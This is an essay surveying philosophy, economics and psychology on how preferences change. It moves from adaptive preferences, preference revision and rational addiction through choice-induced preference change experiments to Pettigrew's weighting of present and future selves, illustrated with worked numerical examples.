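Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that philosophers have focused too much on adaptation. He takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

The cases in this section give this view some support. Circumstances helped form the preferences of both Marta and the obedient wife, but most people worry only about the wife. They would also worry about a rich woman, free to live as she liked, who wanted a husband to order her about. If so, adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for what bothers them. Elster could answer that he objects to a blind drive rather than to adaptation in general, but Marta's change may have come partly from the same drive.

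Enoch thinks that, in an important class of cases, a preference is not autonomous because unjust conditions, which violate the person's rights or entitlements, shaped it in the appropriate way. For example, two remote villages might each lose their only road to the city, one because of a landslide and the other because a landowner illegally closes it. If the young people in both villages gradually stop wanting to leave, Enoch's proposal gives us a reason to doubt that their preferences are autonomous in the landowner's village, but not in the village with the landslide.

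This is odd if autonomy depends only on what happens in a person's mind, because the same thing happened in both villages. It makes more sense if we want to know when other people may use a preference to justify what they do. The landowner can't defend himself by saying that nobody wants to leave any more. The council deciding whether to clear the landslide faces a different question, since it did nothing to make the villagers content.

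### Revising preferences and revising beliefs

Another reply to the view that changing one's preferences is irrational compares preferences with beliefs. People revise their beliefs all the time, and it would be irrational never to do so. It seems arbitrary to hold preferences to a stricter standard.

This shows that change is not irrational in itself. But rational people revise their beliefs in response to evidence. If a man believes on Monday that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and on Friday, having learnt nothing new, that it took place in 1166, his change of belief is irrational. No new information explains a fundamental preference change either, so a critic could use the same analogy to argue that such changes are irrational.

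Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, take the analogy literally. They adapt a standard theory of belief revision, named AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In their model, a person has an existing ranking and encounters a new preference that may conflict with it. The person must accept the new preference and give up no more of the old ranking than necessary.

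Suppose a student prefers medicine to law and law to teaching. By transitivity, she also prefers medicine to teaching. She then comes to prefer teaching to medicine. She can't add this preference and keep the first two, because she would then have a cycle in which she prefers medicine to law, law to teaching and teaching to medicine. She has to give up at least one of the two preferences she started with.

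| What she keeps | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| Medicine above law | Teaching, medicine, law |
| Law above teaching | Law, teaching, medicine |
| Neither | Teaching above medicine, with law unranked |

Haret and Wallner suppose that she also ranks the comparisons themselves by how much she wants to keep each one. If she is more attached to preferring medicine to law than to preferring law to teaching, she ends up with teaching first, then medicine, then law. If she is equally attached to both, she gives up both. Comparisons that don't conflict with the new preference stay as they were. If she had ranked journalism below teaching at the start, it would still come last.

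The new preference plays the role that evidence plays in a theory of belief. In the model it comes from an "authoritative source", and the person has to accept it without question. Haret and Wallner mention moral commitments, second-order preferences and the instructions of someone using a website as possible sources, but they deliberately leave the source open. They aim to ensure that people revise their rankings coherently, whatever they choose to keep. The student would go through the same steps whether she had thought about her future for a year or a recruiter had hypnotised her.

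A theory of belief revision can also require people to accept whatever new information they receive. But we have some independent idea of what makes information about the world worth accepting. For example, a reliable witness's account of a battle is more worth accepting than a dream about it, because the witness saw what happened. It is harder to say what would make a new preference worth accepting.

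Experience is one candidate. But if the student spends a month in a classroom, enjoys it, and learns only what teaching is like, her preference changed because her beliefs did, and nobody objects to that. Another candidate is a change in which features of a job she cares about. If she no longer cares whether her work is intellectual, she has reason to move carpentry up her ranking, but no reason to replace philosophy with mathematical logic. This explains how such a change should affect her ranking of jobs, but not why she was right to stop caring about intellectual work.

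Being unable to have something might also count as evidence. Marta learned a good deal from her failed auditions about what she could expect to achieve, which gave her a reason to make other plans, but she learned nothing from them about how good it is to perform. She could reasonably have given weight to her poor chances when deciding what to care about. Someone else in her position might reasonably have gone on auditioning, because giving up would have betrayed what she valued most.

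Perhaps preferences don't need evidence the way beliefs do. A man who changes his mind about the date of the Battle of Hastings must have been wrong at least once, because the battle had only one date, but a woman who moves from jazz to opera need not have been wrong at any point, unless one kind of music is better for her regardless of which she likes. A critic who thinks there are facts about which music is better for her can object that she changed without evidence about them, but he then has to explain how she could have discovered them.

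## Whether tastes change at all, and what experiments show

Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists can explain apparent changes in taste by changes in prices, incomes, skills and past consumption, while treating tastes themselves as stable over time and similar from person to person. On this view, a woman who moves from jazz to opera may not have changed her tastes. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. If they are right, philosophers who ask whether it is rational for tastes to change are studying something that rarely happens.

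### A trained ear

Stigler and Becker distinguish the things people buy or do from what they want those things for. On their account, an opera listener wants what they call music appreciation, which she produces from her time and skill. Her skill depends on her education and how much she has listened before. Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same while he gets better at listening.

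Suppose a beginner gets 1 unit of enjoyment from an hour of opera and an experienced listener gets 3. With experience, the time needed for one unit falls from 60 minutes to 20. Enjoying opera now takes less time relative to enjoying other activities, so the listener wants more of that enjoyment. Whether she also spends more hours on opera depends on how much more she wants.

| Listener | Units she wants each week | Minutes per unit | Hours of listening |
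|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Experienced, responds strongly | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| Experienced, responds weakly | 9 | 20 | 3 |

Her hours rise only if the number of units she wants more than triples. In economists' terms, her demand for music appreciation must be elastic. Otherwise she enjoys more music in less time.

Listening to music is also an investment, because each hour now makes later hours more rewarding. A beginner therefore has reason to listen more than her present enjoyment alone would justify. This reason weakens as she gets older and has fewer years left to benefit, so Stigler and Becker expect music to be more addictive for the young.

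With heroin, past use has the opposite effect, since it reduces the euphoria from later doses. Suppose a dose gives a user 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 units a year later. Each unit now costs him twice as much, so he cuts back from 10 units to 8, but he needs 1.6 doses to get them instead of 1. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, although his taste for euphoria has not grown. Stigler and Becker say that heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, which reverses the usual explanation that addicts are insensitive to price because they are addicted.

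They treat advertising and fashion similarly. An advertisement leads people to believe, correctly or not, that a product will give them more of something they already want. Fashionable people want social distinction all along, and only the clothes that provide it change. So if a company's campaign makes a man want an expensive watch, it may only have persuaded him that the watch will bring him prestige, which would be a derived change of preference. The opera lover's case is harder to classify. She now prefers an evening at the opera to an evening's walk because she has acquired a skill, but she need not have learnt any fact about opera, and what she wants for its own sake is the same as before.

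### Addiction as a plan

Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea in "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988). In their model, an addict knows how using a drug now will affect his later desire for it, and uses it anyway because the whole course of consumption is the best available to him.

Imagine a woman facing a stressful year followed by a calm one. Smoking would be worth 5 to her in the stressful year. It would also get her hooked, so that in the calm year she could either continue, which is worth −2, or quit, which is worth −8. If she never starts, both years are worth 0.

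| Course | Stressful year | Calm year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes throughout | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Never smokes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smokes, then quits | 5 | −8 | −3 |

She starts smoking and continues, as she planned. In the calm year she wants cigarettes that she would not have wanted otherwise, but she ranks the three courses the same way throughout. Suppose that before she starts, the government announces a tax that will make smoking in the calm year worse by 4. Continuing would then be worth −6, which is still better than quitting, but the total for smoking throughout falls to −1, so she never starts. A rational addict therefore responds today to a tax that begins next year, while someone who ignores the future responds only when the price goes up.

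Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi (2001) found that smoking data fit this prediction. But the prediction only requires smokers to look ahead. A smoker who expects to break her own resolutions, as Ulysses expects to break his, could also cut down when she hears of a coming tax. Another common test of the theory is less reliable. "An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction" (Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst, 2004) showed that this test tends to find addiction where there is none when researchers apply it to aggregate data.

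Elster became a prominent critic of Becker's approach. He objected, among other things, that it does not fit the ambivalence of many addicts, who want more self-control. In the calm year, the smoker in the table would pay up to 2 for a pill that removed her craving, because without the craving she would be at 0 instead of −2. But she would pay nothing to have her cigarettes locked away, since that would leave her at −8. So if real smokers pay to have their cigarettes locked away, their preferences differ from hers.

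The theory also allows for people shaping their own tastes. ArtsJournal's *Gary Becker, the economic way of thinking and the arts* (2014) contrasts it with an older argument for subsidising the arts, that governments should help people develop "higher" tastes. Critics of that argument asked which officials would decide what counted as higher. In Becker and Murphy's theory, people can see for themselves that they would benefit from wanting different things, and can make the effort to change. This is close to what Elster calls character planning, though he had come to doubt how far people can manage it.

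### A fact about people or a rule for economists

Stigler and Becker mostly argue that economists should assume tastes are stable, not that tastes are in fact stable. They say that their thesis can't be proved directly, and that economists should choose between the two views of taste by seeing which gives more useful results. They object to "her tastes changed" as an explanation because an economist who accepts it stops looking for the change in price or income that might have explained what the person did.

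This is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that tastes never change. A doctor may have good reason to look for an infection before blaming stress, even if stress sometimes makes people ill.

It is also hard to see what observation would decide between a change of skill and a change of taste. Write t for the hours a woman spends on opera, s for the enjoyment she gets from each hour, and Z for everything else she consumes. Stigler and Becker give her a fixed utility function U(s × t, Z), in which only s changes. But we could equally define a utility function over hours,

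V_s(t, Z) = U(s × t, Z)

and say that her tastes have changed from V₁ to V₃. The two descriptions imply the same choices in every situation. Stigler and Becker say that their approach yields better predictions, for example that taxes will do little to reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods. Those predictions depend on how s rises or falls with past consumption, though, and an economist who talks about changing tastes can make the same assumptions about that. To show that skill was responsible, one would need separate evidence of it, such as whether she now follows harmonies that she used to miss.

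Some changes are hard to explain this way. Parfit's nobleman, who moves politically from left to right, may have always wanted a just society and changed his mind about how to get one. But if he says he now cares about different things, a defender of stable tastes has to assume that some deeper want stayed the same, and may have no reason to assume this except that the theory requires it.

Stable underlying preferences don't protect people from loss either. Even if Ann's desire for enjoyment never changes, she can still pay to swap a ticket for a book and back again, because merchants trade in tickets and books rather than enjoyment itself.

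Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a different stable element in 2013. In their model, every option has many features, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. She has a fixed ranking of combinations of features, and she prefers one option to another when its motivating features rank higher. Suppose Ann's ranking is

live music > a good story > live music in a crowd

On Monday crowds don't matter to her, so she compares live music with a good story and prefers the concert. On Friday crowds also matter, so she compares live music in a crowd with a good story and prefers the book. She knew all along that the hall would be full, so her beliefs haven't changed, and neither has her ranking of the combinations.

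The model restricts how preferences can change. If Ann has come to mind crowds and nothing else has changed, her ranking of two books she would read alone at home must stay the same. Unlike Stigler and Becker, Dietrich and List accept that her preferences between options do change. They explain how her new preferences are connected to her old ones, but not why crowds began to matter to her or whether they should have.

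### Whether people come to like what they choose

Psychologists have tried to observe preferences changing. In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced a design in which people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort Elster also uses to explain the fox.

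In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that the design can produce this result even when nobody's preferences change. For half a century the result had looked like solid evidence that choosing changes preferences. Suppose a woman's real liking for one print is 8 out of 10 and for another is 6, but her ratings vary a little from moment to moment. Today she gives both a 7. If she has to choose, she will probably pick the print she really likes more. When she rates them again, the most likely scores are 8 and 6. The chosen print's rating has risen by a point and the rejected one's has fallen by a point, although she likes each as much as before.

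To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before the second ranking. The other half chose after it, so their choice could not have affected how they ranked the prints. Chen and Risen then added the number of places the chosen print had risen to the number the rejected print had fallen. The total averaged 2.20 for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

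They also analysed their own data in a traditional way, leaving out students in the first group who had chosen the print they originally ranked lower but keeping everybody in the comparison group. This produced a statistically significant effect (p = 0.046), although the proper comparison showed none.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later argued that the theorem Chen and Risen offered to support their criticism is incorrect as stated. But the experiment, in which students' rankings moved towards choices they had not yet made, does not depend on the theorem.

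Choosing does seem to have some effect of its own. In another experiment by Chen and Risen, 100 students knew they would definitely receive the print they chose. The difference between the groups was then close to significant (p = 0.06), according to Izuma and Murayama (2013) in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Izuma and Murayama also pooled four studies that dealt with the problem and put the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 controlled studies of 2,191 people and estimated the effect at 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that a person who has just chosen shows a larger shift than one who hasn't about 61% of the time.

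Some of this change might be learning, since people who compare two similar prints closely may notice things they had missed. Tali Sharot and colleagues ruled this out by giving participants nothing to compare. As Izuma and Murayama describe the experiment, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but they saw only nonsense strings of letters. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them. The evidence is weak, because the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed one.

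Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, doubted that ratings of holidays nobody would take revealed much about preferences. In a large online experiment in Britain, they used lotteries with real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or worse. For example, if the target is an even chance of £10, almost everyone will take it over an even chance of £8 and reject it for an even chance of £12. Alós-Ferrer and Granic could therefore decide at random who chose the target and who rejected it, without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor worse. Those who had earlier chosen the target picked it almost exactly as often as those who had rejected it.

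This is evidence against the idea that choosing alone changes what people want. It is weaker evidence against dissonance, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic recognise, because nobody feels uncomfortable about turning down £8 for £10, whereas the fox gave up something good.

### The fox in the laboratory

Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019), in *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, ran an experiment closer to the fable. They had 66 hungry people rate snacks, then decide for each snack whether to try to win it by squeezing a handgrip hard enough. Some snacks required more force than the participants could produce, so they sometimes tried and failed. They then rated the snacks again, did another round of squeezing, and rated the snacks a final time.

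On average, people's ratings rose by 0.10 standard deviations for snacks they had tried to win and fell by 0.07 for snacks they had turned down. Ratings rose by 0.03 for snacks left out of the squeezing task. Among the snacks they had tried for, people rated the ones they failed to win lower than the ones they won. Nobody ate anything between ratings, so they could not have learnt how the snacks tasted.

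To rule out the problem that Chen and Risen identified, Vinckier and colleagues compared mathematical models of the data. In some, each snack had a fixed value to a person and only the ratings varied. In others, trying and succeeding changed the value itself. In the best-fitting model, the changed values also affected which snacks people tried for later and how hard they squeezed. This suggests that participants were not just saying that they didn't want the snacks they had failed to get. They would also be a little less likely to try for them again.

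A larger set of experiments points to a different interpretation. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, summarises six studies by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants in the United States and Norway. In most of them, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and received made-up feedback. Sjåstad describes the procedure in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*. Half the participants heard that they had scored in the bottom 20%, and the other half in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they came in the top 10% on the real test.

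People who believed they had done badly in practice expected to enjoy success less than people who believed they had done well. When everyone then received a top score, the two groups were equally happy, so those with poor practice results had underestimated how much they would enjoy succeeding. The exceptions were people with a strong desire to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

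Sjåstad and his colleagues connect this to Elster's adaptive preferences. But these participants, like Aesop's fox, were wrong about what they were missing, and they enjoyed success when it came. By Elster's own classification, that looks more like wishful thinking, and any change in their preferences may have come from the mistake.

The equal happiness at the end is not conclusive either. Going from the bottom 20% to the top 10% is a bigger and more surprising improvement than going from the top 20% to the top 10%. Participants who had really come to care less about the test might have been just as happy as the others because their improvement surprised them more.

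People also adjust to outcomes they did nothing to bring about. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people before the American presidential election of 2000. People who cared about the result judged a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely, but those who were indifferent showed no such pattern. Expecting to have to live with the outcome was enough to change the judgments of people with a stake in it, even though no one had failed at anything.

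### Whether people notice

Elster says that people's preferences adapt without their being aware of it. The best-known experimental support came from patients with amnesia, who seemed to come to prefer what they had chosen even when they could not remember choosing it. Izuma and Murayama point out that this evidence is now doubtful. The false effect that Chen and Risen discovered appears even when people have not chosen yet, so it does not require them to remember a choice. Vinckier and colleagues report that in other studies the shift in preference was more robust when people remembered what they had chosen. This suggests that people are justifying a decision they know they made, though they could still be unaware that it has changed how much they like the item.

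Infants provide better evidence that preferences can change without anyone planning it. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk, which found that choosing shaped preferences in infancy too. The infants weren't acting on a second-order preference about what to like.

Sjåstad suspects that the people in his experiments partly knew what they were doing. After the poor feedback, they said the test had no bearing on who they were or on their future success. He took their delight at a later top score as a sign that "deep inside, they knew" it had mattered. But they may equally have discovered that it mattered only when that score arrived. Their delight is consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require evidence, other than the participants' own statements, of what they believed before the second result.

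### Whether people can foresee the change

Most of the evidence suggests that people are worse at predicting their future tastes than the rational addict, who knows what smoking will do to her, or the sophisticated Ann, who knows on Monday what she will want on Friday.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied photography students choosing which of their prints to keep, some of whom could change their minds later. The students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds ended up liking them less. In a further study, most participants said they would want to be able to change their minds. They preferred the less satisfying arrangement because they didn't foresee that a final decision would help them like what they had. This supports Elster on one point, since people who understood how they adapt would presumably have predicted the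 effect. It also gives a reason for binding oneself that differs from Ulysses' reason, because removing an option can make a person more content with what remains.

Loewenstein and Adler found a similar mistake with ownership. People who didn't yet own a mug underestimated how much money they would want in exchange for it once it was theirs.

Over longer periods, people seem to underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only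 $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

The survey compares different people and relies on their memories, so some of the gap could come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. The concert prices are less open to this objection, since a person only has to remember which band she liked. But they don't quite measure foresight either. Someone may be sure that her taste in music will change without knowing how, so her current favourite is still her best guess about what she will enjoy. She should offer less for the distant concert than for one tomorrow, but she can't plan around a particular new preference, as Ann did.

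People can more easily foresee a change that has already happened to others. Verbeek's Mark, for example, can watch slightly older boys. The photography students had no such example, because they could not see how much more they would have liked their prints if the choice had been final.

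## Choosing when you expect your preferences to change

Leila has to choose between a career in law and one in music. She now finds music much more attractive. But she has seen friends go into law and grow to love it, and she expects that she would too. If she went into music, she expects her enthusiasm would cool a little. Suppose we can put numbers on these present and future preferences.

| Career | Value to Leila now | Value to the later self it would create |
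|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 9 |
| Music | 7 | 5 |

She may have no reason to fault herself for changing in either direction. But she still has to choose, and a different career ranks higher in each column.

### Present aims and whole lives

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished two theories of what a person has most reason to do. On the self-interest theory, she should make her whole life go as well as possible for her, caring about her later years as much as today. On the present-aim theory, she should do whatever best achieves what she wants now. Those wants need not be selfish or short-sighted, since she may want her grandchildren to inherit a forest.

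According to the present-aim theory, Leila should choose music. If her life goes better the more she values it while living it, the self-interest theory probably favours law, because she will have her later preferences for most of her life.

Parfit thought the self-interest theory was an unstable compromise. Its defenders let Leila favour herself over strangers, but not her present self over her later self. They therefore accept that her reasons depend on who she is but deny that they depend on when she is choosing. Parfit asked why anyone should accept the first kind of partiality and reject the second. Past wishes are also a problem for the theory. Suppose a man wanted for years to be a poet and no longer does. Hardly anyone thinks he should write poems for the sake of his younger self, but if all times count equally, it is unclear why his earlier wishes count for nothing.

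The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs (2020) thinks that people should maximise expected utility by their current beliefs and utilities. On his view, someone who will later want the opposite of what she wants now should try to stop her later self from getting it.

Parfit's Russian nobleman does this. In the original example, which Hedden adapted, a young man will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, telling her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as only a corrupted later self. In middle age, he does ask. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound by her promise, because the man she made it to can no longer release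 her. We can understand her feeling without believing that the younger and older man are literally different people.

We may sympathise with the young nobleman more because of his cause than because he came first. Suppose a young miser makes his wife promise never to let him give anything to the poor, and becomes generous at fifty. Few people would want her to hold him to his earlier wishes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a case where the earlier and later preferences differ less morally. Fernando's pension scheme will send a tenth of his pension to effective charities if he signs an irrevocable agreement now. He would like to sign, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Both are decent uses of the money, so it is much less clear whether his present or future preference should decide.

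### When the decision changes the judge

Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in "Big Decisions" (2006) that some choices change people so deeply that they come to judge the choice by a different standard. If Leila becomes a lawyer, she will judge her decision by values she acquired because of it. Her approval will be sincere, but she might equally have approved of a different career if she had chosen it.

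One response is to choose according to one's second-order preferences. Pettigrew attributes something close to this to Ullmann-Margalit, and thinks it gives the right result in some cases. His example is Giang, who cares only for serious things but wishes he cared a little more for frivolous ones. His friend Gail has the balance he would like to have. If spending time with Gail would move him towards that balance, he has a reason to do it.

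But second-order preferences can change too. Leila may now want to be someone who loves music, and if she becomes a lawyer, she may be glad to be someone who loves law. She would then have two answers to the question of which kind of person she would rather be, just as she had two answers to which career she prefers. Like Watson, Pettigrew doubts that second-order preferences have any special authority over first-order ones. A man who loves reality television and wishes he loved Virginia Woolf could resolve the conflict by changing his tastes or by giving up the wish.

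L. A. Paul raised a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learnt any other way, and also change what they care about most. Her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Friends who have become vampires may all say it is wonderful, but they are judging it by the preferences they have as vampires. A human deciding whether to become one cannot imagine what it would be like for her, so on Paul's view she cannot assign it a utility or make the usual calculation.

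*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) limits the scope of this challenge. Paul's cases threaten the use of decision theory to justify a choice or give reasons for it, but they are not counterexamples to decision theory's conditions on preferences, such as transitivity.

Pettigrew answers that not knowing a utility is just another kind of uncertainty. Suppose half the people like Leila who go into law come to value it at 12, and the other half at 6. If she has no idea which group she would join, she can use the average,

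0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9

which is the figure in the table. She need not be able to imagine a day in court.

Paul replies that a choice made this way would not be authentic, because Leila would be deciding how to live without grasping what either life is like from the inside. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like. But someone can want to discover what parenthood is like without being able to imagine it, so this method seems to fall short of Paul's own standard. The standard may also be too high, since a patient who accepts an operation because most people recover well from it does not obviously choose less authentically than one who first imagines the recovery in detail.

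It also isn't clear that imagination fails especially badly for these experiences. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict how happy they will be after transformative events about as often as after ordinary ones. This is some evidence against Paul's view if predicting happiness is a fair measure of imagining a life, which she could deny.

Even if Leila knew for certain that she would come to value law at 9, she would still have to decide how much that should matter now, when she values it at 4.

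### A life judged by the person who leads it

Krister Bykvist's article "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006) gave Pettigrew's book its title. His later paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), contains the best-developed version available of his answer for a simple case. It argues that each possible life should be judged by the attitudes the person would have while leading it. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who could teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would prefer whichever life he chose. He also imagines an unmarried person who will prefer marriage if he stays single, and prefer being single if he marries. In both examples, which life the person prefers depends on what he does.

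Bykvist shows that problems arise even when a person's preference stays the same. In the following version of one of his cases, a positive number means a woman likes a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent to it.

| If she is | Her attitude to single life | Her attitude to married life |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 | −2 |
| Married | 8 | 6 |

Whether or not she marries, she will prefer being single, which suggests that single life is better for her. But she will like her life if she marries and be indifferent to it if she stays single. A life seems good for her if she likes living it but not if she is indifferent to it, which suggests that married life is better. Both inferences are natural, but their conclusions conflict, so at least one must be wrong.

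Bykvist gives up the first. He compares the single woman's rating of single life, 0, with the married woman's rating of married life, 6, and concludes that she is better off married. The married woman rates single life 8, but she isn't leading that life, and he thinks her rating has no bearing on how good it would be. A critic might object that she will regret not being single. Bykvist replies that her 6 is her attitude to her life as a whole, regrets included, so the regret shouldn't be counted again.

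This method would favour law for Leila, by 9 to 5, but it doesn't strictly apply to her. To keep his cases simple, Bykvist assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and he says that conflicts over time need separate treatment. Leila has such a conflict, because her present self, who values law at 4, will live through the first part of a legal career.

If we extend the method by counting only Leila's later attitudes, it faces an objection that Pettigrew makes to a related view. On that view, people should satisfy whatever preferences they have at each moment, so they should accept any change in their values that leaves them more satisfied afterwards. Pettigrew doubts that someone who would accept any such change really values anything now. The extended method would require Leila to take a pill that made her adore filing if she would then value a life of it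 at 20. She would be using on herself something very like the machine in Zinke's example.

Pettigrew also describes a writer, Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows that the wish will fade once she finishes it. She will never have a finished novel while she wants one, yet it still seems perfectly rational for her to write it. She is working towards something she values, and a method that counts only the preferences she will have once the novel is finished leaves this out.

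### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew came to the subject because he had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child. He ranked time with his friends above time with a child of his own, but he had watched some new parents reverse that ranking and thought he might too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later summary, he says that he should treat himself in such a decision as a collective of selves with different values. These selves don't have to be separate people. The comparison lets him borrow methods economists use to combine the preferences of a group.

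His proposal is to average the utilities of the different selves, giving each a weight, and then to choose the option with the highest expected value. With one present and one later self, and a weight w between 0 and 1 on the present self, the value of an outcome is

w × (its value now) + (1 − w) × (its value later)

For Leila this gives

law: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
music: 7w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 2w

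Law scores higher than music when 9 − 5w is greater than 5 + 2w, which means w is below 4/7. If she gives both selves equal weight, law scores 6.5 and music scores 6. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.7, music scores 6.4 and law scores 5.5. Setting w = 1 counts only the present self, and setting w = 0 counts only the later self.

Pettigrew averages the utilities but uses Leila's present probabilities. He defends this difference by comparing her to someone who decides for a group. The members can complain if she relies only on her own tastes, but not if she relies on her own best estimate of the facts, because they all want that estimate to be accurate. He favours an average because any other compromise is further than it needs to be from the people it is meant to represent. For example, if one self values law at 4 and another at 9, a compromise of 11 would be further from both values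 than 9 would be.

The numbers in the table are what Pettigrew calls local utilities, which measure how much a self at one time values each outcome. The averages are global utilities, which he advises Leila to use when deciding. So she can choose law while still preferring music by her local utilities.

The choice then depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks rationality alone places few limits on these weights, but he is sympathetic to giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, through memory or shared values. He also gives past selves some weight when the present self benefits from their sacrifices. A woman whose younger self saved for years to pay for music college might owe that self something even if she is now less interested in music.

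Weighting by closeness can have an odd result when different options lead to different later selves. Suppose Leila gives her later self a weight of 0.4 whichever career she chooses. Music then wins by 6.2 to 6.0. But a musician would be more like her than a lawyer would, so she might raise the musician's weight to 0.8. The value of music falls to 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4, and law wins. Music loses because the self it leads to is closer to her, so that self's lower enthusiasm counts for more. Pettigrew's formula allows weights to vary in this way, though his own worked example keeps them the same for both careers.

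### Whether the numbers share a scale

The calculation requires Leila's 4 and her later 9 to be on the same scale. The standard way of measuring utilities, from a person's choices among gambles, doesn't guarantee this because the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is an old problem for comparing different people's utilities, and R. A. Briggs (2015) pointed out that it also arises for different selves of one person.

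The lawyer exists only if Leila chooses law, so moving the zero of the lawyer's utilities changes law's total but not music's. If we subtract 4 from all the lawyer's utilities, her preferences are the same as before, but law's total becomes 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w, and music wins for any w above 0. If both careers led to the same later self, moving that self's zero would make little difference, since it would raise or lower both totals equally. Because they don't, the threshold of 4/7 is meaningless unless the utilities are on a common scale.

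Pettigrew considers several ways to find one. A simple rule would assign 0 to every self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. But then a man could make ice cream more valuable to himself just by imagining worse tortures, because each new worst outcome would move ice cream higher on the scale. Another approach is to find something a person values equally before and after the change. Leila might say that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever. She probably means that it adds as much to her life as before, but the value of that whole life, including her legal career, has changed.

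Pettigrew's own solution compares differences in value. Suppose Leila now values a dull office job at 2, law at 4 and music at 7. If, as a lawyer, she judges that law has risen in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between the office job and music, then it has risen by 5, to 9. Two such judgements about different outcomes are enough to fix both the zero and the unit.

This is plausible for a lawyer looking back, if she remembers accurately how much she used to care. But Leila has to choose before that lawyer exists, so she must guess what the lawyer would say. The evidence that people predict their later tastes badly is a reason to treat her 9 as a very rough estimate. An error in that estimate matters less when the totals are far apart, but when w is near 4/7, she should probably admit that she can't tell which is higher.

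### Who sets the weights

The weights may change as well. Suppose Fernando values giving to charity at 10 and giving to his children at 4, and expects to reverse these values when he retires. If he always gives a weight of 0.7 to the self who is choosing and 0.3 to the other, charity scores 8.2 now and his children score 5.8. When he retires, the scores reverse. The same rule leads him to opposite decisions, so the younger Fernando again has a motive to bind the older one.

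If he gave both selves equal weight at all times, each option would score 7 and he would have no preference to reverse. But he would then have to care as much about the wishes of a self with quite different values as about his own present wishes. The self-interest theory makes the same demand, and many people find it hard to accept. Pettigrew doesn't insist on equal weights. He argues that a person can be exploitable over time without being irrational, so he agrees with Hedden about the nobleman's wasted inheritance, though Hedden would treat the older self's wishes like a stranger's.

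Sarah Moss raised the more basic objection that Leila's present utilities already include everything she cares about, which may include how satisfied she will be later. If she values law at only 4 after taking into account that she will come to love it, averaging in the later 9 counts her later satisfaction twice.

Pettigrew concedes that this would be right if utilities only summarised her preferences among options. But he thinks they measure something real, the strength of her desires, which she can tell apart from how much weight she wants to give to her desires at other times. The 4 measures how strongly the idea of law attracts her, before she allows for what she will think later.

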